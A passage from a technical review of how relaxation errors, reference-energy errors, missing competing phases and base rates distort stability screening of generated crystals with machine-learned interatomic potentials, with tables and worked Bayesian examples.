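| eqV2-DeNS | 13 | 29 | 43 | 12 → 40 | 13 → 47 |
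| MatterSim | 21 | 40 | 43 | 25 → 30 | 16 → 56 |
| MACE | 24 | 45 | 48 | 23 → 31 | 24 → 66 |
| CHGNet | 32 | 51 | 55 | 31 → 38 | 34 → 72 |
| eSEN | 13 | 33 | 57 | 12 → 49 | 13 → 67 |
| eqV2 | 49 | 59 | 62 | 76 → 70 | 20 → 54 |

Relaxation raised the overall error of every potential, including ORB-MPtrj and the two eqV2 models. These three predict forces directly, so their predicted energy may not fall as the crystal relaxes. For seven of the nine potentials, moving the atoms caused nearly all of the increase, and letting the cell relax too added at most 4 meV/atom. For most potentials, the increase was concentrated in the lower-symmetry crystals. ORB-MPtrj's error more than tripled in those crystals and hardly changed in the others.

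eSEN and eqV2-DeNS are the two exceptions. Freeing the cell raised their errors by 24 and 14 meV/atom, respectively, and errors also rose for crystals of higher symmetry. Nong and colleagues trace part of eSEN's error to pure elements whose energies it predicts too low. This makes compounds containing those elements look less stable, so the jump from 13 to 57 isn't all one-sided.

The errors behind these averages are also very uneven. With ORB-MPtrj, about 75% of hull distances were within 0.01 eV/atom of the DFT value and about 99% were within 0.1. Those shares barely changed between the three settings, but the larger errors grew, especially for crystals that DFT places more than 0.2 eV/atom above the hull, where the mean error nearly doubled. Much of the increase thus seems to come from unstable crystals whose energy falls a long way, as the *f*²/2*k* estimate suggests. This matters less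 for a screen than the averages suggest, because a crystal 1 eV/atom above the hull can fall by 0.3 and still be rejected, although one at 0.25 that falls by 0.2 will pass a limit of 0.1.

Low symmetry may matter partly because it gives small force errors more directions in which to act. If symmetry pins an atom to a point, the force on it is zero in any potential that treats rotated copies of a crystal alike, so relaxation can't start moving it. Nong and colleagues suspect a deeper cause, that the potentials don't build in the symmetry of individual space groups. They forced each crystal to keep its space group while CHGNet relaxed it, and the errors didn't improve. I'd expect that result under either explanation, because the constraint restricts little in a crystal with little symmetry.

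 The result is weak evidence for both explanations.

The Materials Project's standard settings stop a DFT relaxation when the energy stops changing, with no direct limit on the forces, so some of the test crystals may not be true DFT minima. For those crystals, part of the energy drop during relaxation with the learned potential would be real rather than an error in the potential. Fresh DFT calculations on the crystals whose energy dropped most would show how many of them are not true minima.

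### The rival explanation: softening

Deng and colleagues had already found that three older potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, systematically underpredicted energies and forces away from energy minima, making the energy landscape too flat. They call this softening and attribute it to training data drawn from near the minima, where large forces are rare.

To measure the softening, they took 1,000 compounds outside the training data, simulated each one at 1,000 kelvin, and picked ten distorted geometries per compound. They plotted each potential's forces against the DFT forces and fitted a line. A slope of 1 means no softening. The slope was below 1 for over 90% of the compounds with all three potentials.

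Much of the error was easy to remove. For Li₂B₃PO₈, CHGNet had a slope of 0.859 and a mean force error of 0.190 eV/Å. Multiplying its energy by one constant, fitted to a single distorted geometry, raised the slope to 0.965 and cut the force error to 0.166 eV/Å. Retraining all its parameters on ten geometries cut the force error to 0.125 eV/Å.

If softening caused the relaxation errors, better training data should cure them. Nong and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that it doesn't, and neither is strong:

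- eqV2 learned from OMat24, a set of over 100 million structures that includes many far from any minimum, and it still put many energies too low. But it also put many too high. Nong and colleagues found that almost half of the relaxations in one part of OMat24 had stopped with forces above 0.1 eV/Å, so the data had a different flaw.
- They retrained the last convolutional layer of CHGNet on about 850,000 snapshots of low-symmetry crystals, and the errors remained. Those snapshots came from MPtrj, so they had the same bias towards minima that Deng and colleagues blame.

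A better objection follows from the correction, which multiplies the energy surface by a constant. This makes the valleys steeper or shallower but doesn't move their lowest points, so uniform softening can't pull a crystal away from its DFT minimum. It can only increase the energy drop *f*²/2*k* caused by some other force error *f*, because it reduces the stiffness *k*.

Hart and Pursley's data allow a more direct check. They compared each potential's shear modulus (its resistance to a change of shape) with DFT for about 800 crystals. They also measured formation-energy errors on the AFLOW metals, both at the DFT geometry and after relaxation, leaving out misses above 1 eV/atom:

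| Potential | Shear modulus relative to DFT | Error at DFT geometry (meV/atom) | Error after relaxation (meV/atom) | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CHGNet | 0.48 | 101.7 | 126.5 | 24.8 |
| M3GNet | 0.71 | 50.1 | 63.3 | 13.2 |
| Orb-v3 | 0.97–1.03 | 20.2 | 35.8 | 15.6 |
| MACE-MPA | 0.97–1.03 | 21.6 | 33.0 | 11.4 |
| UMA | 0.97–1.03 | 17.9 | 28.5 | 10.6 |
| GRACE-2L | 0.97–1.03 | 21.0 | 29.8 | 8.8 |

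CHGNet is the softest potential and its error grows the most during relaxation, so softening may well add to the error. But relaxation adds more error to Orb-v3, which has about the right stiffness, than to M3GNet. Softening therefore looks like a real defect of the older potentials but at most a partial cause of the relaxation error.

### Valleys that DFT doesn't have

Sometimes a learned potential has an energy minimum that DFT does not. In *Symmetry-restricted energy landscapes as a benchmark for machine learned interatomic potentials*, Parackal, Armiento and Trybel (2026) looked for such minima by moving two groups of atoms over a grid of positions and mapping the energy with DFT and several potentials. For AlTiN₃, MACE-MPA-0 had a minimum where DFT and the other MACE models had none, and relaxations got trapped in it. Near the true minimum, MACE-MPA-0 matched DFT reasonably well, so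 a test that starts from known DFT geometries could easily miss the problem. Hart and Pursley found a similar case in pure iron, where MACE-MPA shrank one cell by 30% and put its energy 0.94 eV/atom below that of every sound iron structure.

Learned potentials can also fail when atoms are too close together. Parackal and colleagues mapped the energy of W₂N₃, a recently made compound absent from the training data. Every potential they tested found the right minimum, but the energies from SevenNet-0 and CHGNet dropped sharply at short distances, where the true energy rises steeply. Parackal and colleagues treat distances between tungsten atoms below about 2.2 Å as outside the meaningful range, but the common validity rule allows distances down to 0.5 Å. A cell can therefore pass this rule and start its relaxation in a region where the potential pulls atoms together.

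A potential can also split one real energy minimum into several. Marcial and colleagues ran crystal searches with twelve potentials and found that some of them wrongly predict that a stable structure is unstable to small distortions, and surround it with low-symmetry copies. If each copy looks like a separate candidate, the screening wastes DFT calculations relaxing them all back to the same crystal.

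### Relaxing half a million experimental structures

In *Assessing the Reliability of Foundational Machine Learning Potentials*, Šlepavičius, Vaitkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether a crystal that barely changes during relaxation can be assumed to be sound. They used the Crystallography Open Database, a public collection of 522,086 mostly experimental structures. After removing disordered and inconsistent entries, they relaxed the remaining 317,457 with M3GNet until the largest force fell below 0.1 eV/Å. Of these, 314,153 (99.0%) converged without a large change in volume.

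A relaxation can converge to a wrong structure. In metallocenes, molecules with a metal atom sandwiched between two flat carbon rings, M3GNet started from correct structures but stretched the carbon–carbon bonds and pushed the hydrogen atoms out of the plane. CHGNet, PET-MAD and PET-OAM left the rings intact. M3GNet and CHGNet both distorted thiophene, a ring containing sulfur, while the two PET models preserved it. These are organic groups, so these particular failures matter less for oxides and alloys.

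Relaxation also left some wrong structures nearly unchanged. One entry had carbon in place of nitrogen at one site, another had carbon in place of boron, and none of the four potentials moved the atoms much in either. In a ruthenium compound with a misplaced chlorine atom, M3GNet and CHGNet moved the atom up to 1.9 Å towards its true position, while the PET models, which were better at preserving correct structures, left it in place. Missing hydrogen atoms were easier to detect because all four potentials changed those structures substantially.

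Šlepavičius and colleagues also inspected 327 structures by hand and found no threshold on energy, force or displacement that separated the valid structures from the invalid ones. The most useful threshold was a starting force of 50 eV/Å. Of the 34 inspected structures above it, 33 were invalid before or after relaxation, even though their relaxations had converged. Many invalid structures had starting forces below the threshold.

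Atoms can also move little during relaxation because the potential is poor. CHGNet displaced atoms considerably less than the other three potentials. Šlepavičius and colleagues link this to softening, in which the predicted forces are too small and so drop below the stopping threshold sooner. Szymanski and Bartel's screen used CHGNet with the same threshold of 0.1 eV/Å, so some of its candidates may not have reached the energy minimum.

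Misassigned elements are the most worrying error in a generated crystal. If a generator puts the wrong element on a plausible site, as in those two database entries, the relaxed geometry is unlikely to reveal the mistake. Only the energy can reveal it, provided the potential predicts that energy correctly for an arrangement that may be rare in its training data.

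## Errors in the reference energies that decide stability

Relaxation errors affect the candidate's energy. The energies of the phases it could separate into can be wrong too, and an error there counts just as much in the hull distance. If the candidate's energy is off by $\delta_c$ and the energy of each competing phase *k* is off by $\delta_k$, the hull distance is off by

$$\Delta d = \delta_c - \sum_k w_k\,\delta_k$$

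where $w_k$ is the share of the candidate's atoms that would go into phase *k*. The shares add up to 1. In the A₃B example, the share of AB is one half. If the energy of AB is 0.04 eV/atom too high, the hull at A₃B is 0.02 too high, and a crystal that really lies 0.01 above the hull appears 0.01 below it.

The formula assumes that the list of competing phases is complete, and often it isn't.

### Missing phases

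The surrogate predicted an energy of −0.52 eV/atom for A₃B, 0.02 below the hull formed by A and AB. Suppose a compound A₂B exists at −0.80 eV/atom and the database lacks it. (The A₂B in the first section was much less strongly bound.) Three of the four atoms in A₃B could form A₂B, leaving one atom of pure A, so the correct hull energy at A₃B is 0.75 × (−0.80) = −0.60 eV/atom. The candidate now lies 0.08 above the hull, although its energy hasn't changed. It still passes a limit of 0.1 eV/atom but fails the strict test.

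Adding a phase can lower the hull but never raise it, so missing phases can only make crystals look more stable than they are. If the database holds no compounds of the elements in question, the hull is flat at zero, the hull distance equals the formation energy, and any crystal with a negative formation energy counts as a discovery.

Gadallah and Ismail (2026), in *One phase can overturn a stability verdict*, work through a real case, Mg₂IrH₆. A machine-learning search over more than a million candidates had proposed this compound as a superconductor at ambient pressure and placed it on the hull. A second study put it about 60 meV/atom above. Gadallah and Ismail rebuilt the hull from Alexandria, a large open database of DFT calculations, first with only 29 compositions of magnesium, iridium and hydrogen and then with all 241. They also added the 212 absent compositions one at a time:

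| Added to the 29 compositions | Hull distance of Mg₂IrH₆ (meV/atom) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | −63.6 |
| Mg₂IrH₄ | +18.0 |
| Mg₂IrH₅ | +58.9 |
| Mg₃Ir₂H₁₂ | +63.9 |
| Mg₂IrH₇ | +67.6 |
| All 212 | +85.5 |

None of the other 208 compositions changed the sign on its own. The result depended on a few close chemical neighbours, so the overall size of a database is a poor guide to whether it covers a particular candidate. Electron counts partly explain the pattern. Mg₂IrH₅ has a filled electron shell around each iridium atom, whereas Mg₂IrH₆ has one electron too many. That extra electron makes Mg₂IrH₆ a metal, and hence a superconductor candidate, but it also means that the compound has to compete for stability with closed-shell compounds.

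A fresh DFT calculation of the ten decisive phases gave +89.75 meV/atom, close to the database's value. Experimenters have since made Mg₂IrH₇ above 40 gigapascals and Mg₂IrH₅ on releasing the pressure, and they report that Mg₂IrH₆ doesn't form spontaneously. Missing phases don't fully explain the published disagreement, because the study that reported Mg₂IrH₆ as stable already had Mg₂IrH₄ and Mg₂IrH₅ on its hull. That study used PBEsol, a variant of the PBE approximation, and its hull differed from the Alexandria one at several compositions.

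Gadallah and Ismail also removed compositions from the full set, and no single removal made Mg₂IrH₆ stable again. They conclude that a finding of instability is robust. This is true in crowded systems like this one, where another phase takes the place of the one removed, but not in sparse systems. For example, Mg₂IrH₆ is unstable when the set contains only the 29 compositions plus Mg₂IrH₇, and removing Mg₂IrH₇ makes it stable again. In any system, adding new phases can't make a crystal that already lies above the hull stable, as long as the energies are right.

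The effect is also large across whole databases. GNoME is Google DeepMind's collection of several hundred thousand crystals predicted to be stable. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, analysed 139,541 of them that DeepMind had recalculated with r²SCAN, a more elaborate approximation than PBE. Of these, 13.0% lie above the hull of Materials Project entries, and 25.8% lie above a larger hull that adds other databases and apparently GNoME's own crystals. The two figures differ only because of the reference hull, and the second is rough because the larger hull may mix energies from different approximations.

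The increase also varies with chemistry. Among four-element compounds, the unstable share rises from 4.0% to 14.5% for metallic compounds without lanthanides or 3d metals (scandium to zinc), and from 30.7% to 37.4% for oxides with a 3d metal and no lanthanide. The larger rise among the metallic compounds would be expected if the Materials Project covers oxides better than alloys. Aduru also cites a separate recheck in which only 298 of 603 crystals stayed stable on complete hulls.

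### A small reference set and a large one

Benchmark scores for generators depend on the reference energies in the same way. In LeMat-GenBench, Betala and colleagues took 2,500 crystals from most generators and predicted the energy of each valid one with three potentials (MACE-MP, UMA and Orb-v3). They also used each potential to predict the energies of all the crystals in LeMat-Bulk, which gave each potential its own hull. The reported hull distance is the average of the three distances. The main results use the submitted geometries without relaxation.

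They ran the same test with MP-20 as the reference. The table adds their stable and metastable shares together for the looser limit:

| Source of crystals | At or below the hull, MP-20 → LeMat-Bulk | Within 0.1 eV/atom, MP-20 → LeMat-Bulk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PLaID++ | 27.2% → 6.4% | 76.8% → 74.0% |
| MatterGen | 4.5% → 0.5% | 42.4% → 36.5% |
| DiffCSP | 5.7% → 1.1% | 37.1% → 33.3% |
| LLaMat2-CIF | 3.9% → 0.4% | 39.6% → 36.1% |
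| Crystal-GFN | 5.7% → 0% | 6.5% → 0% |
| Random filling of known structure types | 5.4% → 0.1% | 24.2% → 15.9% |
| Materials Project, experimental | 18.6% → 2.2% | 69.0% → 65.4% |

The strict share falls by a factor of four or more for every source, while the looser share mostly falls by a few percentage points. For most sources, the larger reference lowers the hull only a little, but enough to push many crystals from just below it to just above. Rates of stable, unique and novel (S.U.N.) crystals fall further because LeMat-Bulk also contains more known structures. DiffCSP went from 103 S.U.N. crystals to one, and MatterGen from 92 to two. PLaID++, a language model tuned to score well against MP-20, had the highest rate on LeMat-Bulk, at 0.9%.

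Crystal-GFN gave different results. Its developers optimised it for low formation energy, and 143 of its crystals fell below the MP-20 hull, although its average crystal lay 1.6 eV/atom above. After relaxation with UMA, the number below the hull rose to 389. None fell below the LeMat-Bulk hull before or after relaxation, and before relaxation none of the 143 came within 0.1 eV/atom of it. Competing phases missing from MP-20 would produce this pattern, and a generator optimised against a sparse reference may favour the chemical systems where such phases are missing.

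The random structures are a less clear case. Betala and colleagues had kept only those that CHGNet placed within 0.1 eV/atom of the Materials Project hull. They attribute the poor result on LeMat-Bulk to its larger set of competing phases, but this cannot explain most of the loss, because only 24.2% pass even against MP-20, which holds fewer phases than the full Materials Project. Unrelaxed geometries account for some of the loss, since relaxing with UMA raises the MP-20 figure to 39.2%. The rest probably reflects disagreement between CHGNet and the other potentials.

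The strict figures are also too low to serve as discovery rates. Only 2.2% of crystals that chemists have made count as stable against LeMat-Bulk. Most of these crystals are already in LeMat-Bulk, so each is compared with its own entry and can at best tie with it. Its average score is zero only if it ties under all three potentials.

### Which energies go into the hull

The candidate's energy comes from a learned potential, while the energies of the known phases can come from DFT or from the same potential. With a fixed DFT hull, the competing phases have no surrogate error, so the full error in the candidate's energy carries over to its hull distance. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* uses such a hull, built from Materials Project energies, and notes that the average error in hull distance then equals the average error in formation energy. With a self-consistent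 hull, computed with the potential itself, errors that the candidate shares with its competitors cancel.

| Error in the potential | Fixed DFT hull | The potential's own hull |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same offset for every atom of an element, in compounds and in the pure element | Counts in full | Cancels |
| Error shared by a family of similar compounds | Counts in full | Mostly cancels if the competitors belong to the family |
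| Error in one competing phase | No effect | Counts, in the opposite direction |
| Error in the candidate alone | Counts in full | Counts in full |
| False low-energy structure of a pure element | No effect if DFT supplies the elemental energies | Distorts the hull wherever the pure element competes |

Neither kind of hull helps with a missing phase.

To compare the two, Betala and colleagues took known crystals from LeMat-Bulk and treated their DFT labels as the truth. They scored each potential with F1, which combines precision (the share of crystals called stable that are stable) and recall (the share of stable crystals that the potential finds) and equals 1 when both are perfect. With stable defined as within 0.01 eV/atom of the hull:

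| Potential | F1, DFT hull | F1, own hull | Mean error in hull distance, DFT hull (eV/atom) | Mean error in hull distance, own hull (eV/atom) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orb-v3 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| UMA | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.012 | 0.007 |

They report that averaging the three potentials gives an error of 0.035 on the DFT hull, worse than any potential alone, and explain that averaging can compound different biases. But on the same crystals, an ensemble's mean error can't exceed that of its worst member, because the error of an average is never larger than the average size of the individual errors. The figures probably come from different sets of crystals. On the potentials' own hulls, the ensemble's error was 0.011.

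The improvement for Orb-v3 and UMA is large, but the test favoured them. Both potentials were trained on OMat24, which contains distorted versions of Alexandria crystals, and Alexandria is one of LeMat-Bulk's sources. A new candidate is less similar to the training data, and its error has less in common with the errors of known phases.

The gain may also come mostly from matching energy conventions. In the alloy benchmark, Hart and Pursley computed formation energies from each potential's own elemental energies, which already removes a shift shared by all structures of an element. They then compared each potential's own hull with AFLOW's. For eleven of the twelve main potentials, the average error in hull distance was within 2.5 meV/atom of the average error in formation energy, so using the potential's own hull cancelled almost no further error. They also reported a difference of 13.5 meV/atom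 between OMat24's DFT settings and the Materials Project's, about the size of the errors of Orb-v3 and UMA against the DFT hull.

A self-consistent hull doesn't guarantee a correct stability prediction. When Gadallah and Ismail evaluated the Mg–Ir–H phases with three learned potentials, Mg₂IrH₆ was on the hull calculated with each potential, although it is 85 to 90 meV/atom above the hull in DFT.

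Relaxing only the candidates can also make their energies inconsistent with the reference energies. LeMat-GenBench's reference energies appear to come from the stored DFT geometries, so when a potential relaxes the candidates, their energies fall but the hull does not change. The effect appears even in known crystals, which DFT has already relaxed. After relaxation with UMA, the stable share rose from 4.0% to 10.7% for experimental Materials Project crystals and from 5.8% to 12.3% for AFLOW crystals. Some of the gains that Betala and colleagues report for generators after relaxation must have the same cause. Relaxing the reference phases with the same potential could remove the inconsistency, but it would introduce a different problem.

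### How one element can spoil every compound that contains it

Hart and Pursley let each potential set its own elemental references by relaxing many structures of each element and taking the lowest energy. A single structure with a wrongly low energy can therefore spoil a reference. For MACE-MPA, that structure was the collapsed iron cell, whose energy was 0.94 eV/atom too low. The potential's energies for iron compounds were fine, but formation energy is calculated by subtracting the energy of pure iron, so each compound's formation energy was wrong in proportion to its iron content.

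Let A be iron in the running example, with the DFT energies for the compounds:

| | Correct iron reference | Iron reference 0.94 eV/atom too low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formation energy of AB (eV/atom) | −1.00 | −0.53 |
| Formation energy of A₃B (eV/atom) | −0.46 | +0.245 |
| Hull at A₃B (eV/atom) | −0.50 | −0.265 |
| Hull distance of A₃B (eV/atom) | +0.04 | +0.51 |

A₃B, a good metastable candidate, now looks too unstable to pursue. Its hull distance is off by 0.47 because half of its atoms would become pure iron if it decomposed. The hull distance of AB₃ would not change, since AB₃ competes with AB and pure B, and the errors in the two iron-containing phases cancel. Many alloys are much less strongly bound than AB, though. An alloy that is half iron, with a formation energy of −0.10, would move to +0.37, and the screen would discard it before any DFT calculation could reveal the mistake.

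Other potentials made similar errors. DPA-3 predicted that an expanded gadolinium cell was more than 1 eV/atom lower in energy than the element's normal structure, and eSEN predicted that a caesium cell was about 3.6 eV/atom lower than caesium's physically reasonable structures. UMA and eSEN also made the unphysical prediction that isolated atoms of some elements are more stable than the solid.

Hart and Pursley remove such structures with three rules before choosing the reference:

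1. They reject isolated atoms, meaning AFLOW's cells with one atom in a cube 15 Å wide.
2. They reject any group of structures more than 0.5 eV/atom below the rest of the element's structures, if the group holds at most 20% of them.
3. They reject any structure whose volume differs from AFLOW's by more than 25% after relaxation while its space group stays the same.

The screen rejected 4,500 structures, and the second rule caught nothing that the others missed. It moved ten elemental references by more than 0.01 eV/atom, across five potentials. The average error in formation energy, leaving out misses above 1 eV/atom, fell sharply for three of them:

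| Potential | Before screening (meV/atom) | After screening (meV/atom) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MACE-MPA | 48.2 | 33.0 |
| eSEN | 38.6 | 25.5 |
| UMA | 35.0 | 28.5 |

Before screening, MACE-MPA looked 16 meV/atom worse than MACE-OMAT, which has the same design but was trained on the larger OMat24 set. After screening, they differed by 0.3 meV/atom, because the apparent advantage of more training data had come from one iron cell.

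The thresholds fit the failures that Hart and Pursley found. The 0.5 eV/atom threshold lies between the largest real difference among an element's structures, about 0.25 eV/atom, and the smallest false one, 0.94 eV/atom. The 25% volume limit leaves less margin, because the collapsed iron cells shrank by 29 to 31%, and a milder collapse could pass. There are fewer than a hundred elements to check, however, so a group that screens thousands of candidates can compare every elemental reference with DFT by hand.

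### Reference energies from DFT

Fixed hulls avoid these failures but depend on DFT databases, which disagree with one another. Hart and Pursley compared identical metallic crystals across databases. The typical difference in formation energy was 5.8 meV/atom between AFLOW and Alexandria, 8.4 between AFLOW and the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD), and 18.0 between AFLOW and the Materials Project. A few large disagreements raise the average differences to between 16 and 30 meV/atom.

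These differences also change verdicts. With stable defined as within 25 meV/atom of the hull, they scored Alexandria against AFLOW as if it were a learned potential:

| Source of energies | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alexandria (DFT) | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| eSEN | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| MACE-MPA | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| CHGNet | 0.31 | 0.84 |

About one in ten of the crystals that are stable in AFLOW are not stable in Alexandria, a second DFT database, though this comparison is approximate because it uses only the crystals that both databases hold. Some of the apparent surrogate error in a benchmark may therefore be disagreement between DFT databases. CHGNet's error rate is far higher than that, since more than two in three of the alloys it classified as stable were not.

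Some database entries are wrong. Hart and Pursley looked for alloys for which eight potentials agreed closely with one another but differed from AFLOW by more than 0.3 eV/atom. After they corrected for offsets between elements, 10,861 remained. Alexandria contained the same crystal for 3,794 of these and agreed with the potentials in 83% of them. In the other 643 cases, the two databases agreed and all the potentials were wrong, most often for compounds of heavy transition metals such as platinum and iridium. Agreement among potentials is therefore useful for finding bad reference entries, but it doesn't prove that an entry is wrong.

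A similar search found 426 errors in Alexandria. In all but two, the energy was too high, typically by 0.43 eV/atom, and in most of them Alexandria's calculation had missed a magnetic state that AFLOW found. An energy this much too high can remove a real competitor from the hull. Candidates are then assessed as if that phase were missing, even though a search of the database would find an entry for it.

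Databases also differ in their corrections. *ORCHID* (2026) builds hulls from both the Materials Project and OQMD but never averages or directly compares them, because their energy references and corrections differ. The same caution applies when a potential trained under one convention is judged against a hull that follows another. Hart and Pursley suggest fitting one energy constant per element to DFT calculations in the chemical system of interest and subtracting these constants. In their test, this cut CHGNet's error from 127 to 72 meV/atom, M3GNet's from 63 to 56 and MatterSim-5M's from 52 to 41, but it removed only 1 to 3 meV/atom for the other nine potentials. CHGNet's constants barely tracked the known differences between the Materials Project's and AFLOW's elemental energies, so its offsets look more like a bias in the potential than an inherited convention. CHGNet's remaining 72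 meV/atom error varies from structure to structure, so changing the reference energies cannot remove it.

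## How small energy errors become wrong verdicts on stability

Errors from relaxation and reference energies often shift a hull distance by some tens of meV/atom. Betala and colleagues, who argue for building hulls from a potential's own energies, note that even a small systematic shift can move a crystal across the stability limit. The harm an error does therefore depends on how many candidates lie close to the limit, which an average error does not measure.

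### Accurate formation energies, poor verdicts

*A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies* (Bartel, Trewartha and colleagues, 2020) showed the problem with a test of seven models on 85,014 compositions from the Materials Project. Other groups had recently claimed that machine learning could predict formation energies about as accurately as DFT. Six of the models used only the chemical formula, and the crudest, ElFrac, used just the fraction of each element. The seventh, CGCNN, also used the crystal structure.

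Formation energies in this set averaged −1.42 eV/atom, with a typical deviation of 0.95. Hull distances averaged 0.06 eV/atom, with a typical deviation of 0.12, and had almost no correlation with formation energy. The five more elaborate formula-only models had formation-energy errors 27–74% lower than ElFrac's. Bartel and colleagues built hulls from each model's predictions. The errors in hull distance were about as large as those in formation energy, although hull distances vary far less. Four of the five models hardly improved on ElFrac's hull distances. These models had learned which broad families of compounds have low energies, but not how to separate a stable compound from its close chemical relatives.

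About 60% of the compounds were unstable, so a model that called every compound unstable would have been right about 60% of the time. Five of the six formula-only models were right 58–65% of the time, and the sixth, a neural network called Roost, was right 76% of the time. Bartel and colleagues also give false positive rates of 25–38%, which they describe as the chance that a compound predicted to be stable is not. That description can't be right for all the models. If 60% of compounds are unstable, a model can be right less than 60% of the time only if more than half of the compounds it predicts to be stable are unstable. The rates must be the share of unstable compounds that each model wrongly predicted to be stable. The gap between the two quantities grows as stable crystals become rarer.

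A harder test used oxides of lithium, manganese and one further transition metal, a family that matters for battery cathodes. The Materials Project held 267 of these compounds, of which only nine were stable. Bartel and colleagues retrained every model without the 267 compounds, then used it to predict their stability. No formula-only model found more than three of the nine stable compounds, and the one that found three also classified 24 unstable compounds as stable. The team then added about 13,400 hypothetical compositions that obey simple charge rules. Each model now classified between 507 and 685 compounds as stable, and none found more than two of the nine. Models trained directly on hull distance did worse still, classifying all 267 original compounds as unstable.

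CGCNN did much better, finding five of the nine with six false positives. But it had the advantage of taking each compound's DFT-relaxed structure as input, which isn't available in a screen.

DFT formation energies differ from experiment by 0.1–0.2 eV/atom, but DFT's stability predictions are still useful because similar compounds share much of the error, which cancels when their energies are compared. To test whether the learned models' errors also cancel, Bartel and colleagues added random errors of the same sizes to the true formation energies and rebuilt the hulls. The resulting errors in hull distance were 26% larger than CGCNN's and 80% larger than Roost's. The models' errors therefore cancelled to some extent, but not enough for Roost to find stable compounds in the sparse lithium–manganese family.

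### How rare stable crystals are

About 40% of the Materials Project entries were on the hull, because most of them are known compounds. The share is much lower among newly proposed crystals, and this base rate strongly affects how far a stability verdict can be trusted.

Suppose a group screens 10,000 candidates, of which 500 are stable. The surrogate finds 80% of the stable ones and wrongly passes 5% of the rest:

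| | Surrogate passes | Surrogate rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable under DFT | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Unstable under DFT | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

The surrogate classifies 9,425 crystals correctly, so its accuracy is 94%. Its precision is 400/875, or 46%, so more than half of the DFT calculations on its shortlist are for unstable crystals. Rejecting every crystal would have been 95% accurate but would have identified no stable ones.

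In general, if a share $\pi$ of the candidates is stable, and the surrogate passes a share $r$ of the stable ones (its recall) and a share $f$ of the unstable ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

With $r$ and $f$ fixed at 0.80 and 0.05, the base rate alone changes the outcome a great deal:

| Share of candidates that are stable | Accuracy | Precision | DFT calculations per stable crystal, with the screen | Without it |
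| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 89% | 91% | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 15.3% | 93% | 74% | 1.3 | 6.5 |
| 5% | 94% | 46% | 2.2 | 20 |
| 1% | 95% | 14% | 7.2 | 100 |

As stable crystals become rarer, a screen's accuracy rises while its precision falls, so accuracy is a poor guide to how the screen will perform. A screen with low precision can still be useful. When 1% of candidates are stable, six in seven of the crystals it approves are unstable, but it cuts the number of first-principles calculations needed to find each stable one by a factor of about 14.

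The low rows are the realistic ones. In the DFT test by Szymanski and Bartel, the share of novel crystals that were stable ranged from 1.4% to 9.2% across methods. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026) made 8,000 new candidates by substitution in *CrystalJev* and ran DFT on a random sample. Of the 1,984 that gave a result, 113 (5.7%) were stable.

A looser limit on hull distance makes precision look better because it raises the base rate, the share of all crystals that qualify. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026) predicts hull distance from a potential's embeddings. Its top 1% of crystals had a precision of 98–99% at a limit of 0.1 eV/atom, which 67% of all the crystals met, and 69–74% at a limit of zero, which 22% met.

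### Why approved crystals are worse than predicted

The table above treats all unstable crystals alike, but a surrogate is much more likely to pass a crystal 0.02 eV/atom above the hull than one 0.5 eV/atom above it. A simple model that accounts for distance assumes that the candidates' true hull distances $x$ follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. The surrogate predicts $p = x + \varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ is independent of $x$ and normally distributed with mean zero and variance $e^2$, so the surrogate is unbiased.

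What is the likely true value of a crystal once the surrogate has predicted $p$? Bayes' rule makes the probability of $x$ proportional to how common such crystals are, times how often the surrogate would make the error needed:

$$P(x \mid p) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left[-\frac{(x-m)^2}{2s^2}\right]\exp\!\left[-\frac{(p-x)^2}{2e^2}\right]$$

The exponent is quadratic in $x$, so the result is another normal distribution, and its mean is where the exponent peaks. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(x-m)/s^2 = (p-x)/e^2$, and solving for $x$ gives

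$$E[x \mid p] = m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(p-m)$$

The expected true value lies a fraction $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of the way from the candidates' average to the prediction. The variance of the true value around this expected value is $s^2e^2/(s^2+e^2)$.

Suppose a pool of crystals has a mean hull distance of 0.15 eV/atom, and the true distances and the surrogate's errors both have a standard deviation of 0.10. The surrogate predicts −0.10 for one crystal, which looks comfortably stable. That prediction is 0.25 below the mean, and the expected true value is half that far below it, at 0.15 − 0.125 = +0.025. The crystal is probably unstable, with only a 36% chance of lying at or below the hull. This happens because the pool holds about ten times as many crystals near +0.025 as near −0.10, and the surrogate's errors will have put some of them at −0.10.

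A better surrogate makes strong predictions trustworthy quickly. It helps much less with predictions right at the hull:

| Standard deviation of the error (eV/atom) | Expected true value if predicted −0.10 | Chance of being stable | Expected true value if predicted 0 | Chance of being stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | +0.025 | 36% | +0.075 | 14% |
| 0.05 | −0.050 | 87% | +0.030 | 25% |
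| 0.02 | −0.090 | over 99% | +0.006 | 38% |

Real pools aren't normal, but near the hull they have the same slope. Kang and colleagues looked at the predictions of 65 models for the test crystals of Matbench Discovery, the benchmark described below. For every crystal that lies up to 25 meV/atom below the hull, this set has 1.6 that lie up to 25 meV/atom above it. Kang and colleagues assumed that the density of crystals grows as $e^{\kappa x}$ near the hull, and that the model's errors there have mean $b$ and standard deviation $e$. Then

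$$P(\text{stable} \mid p) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b - \kappa e^2 - p}{e}\right)$$

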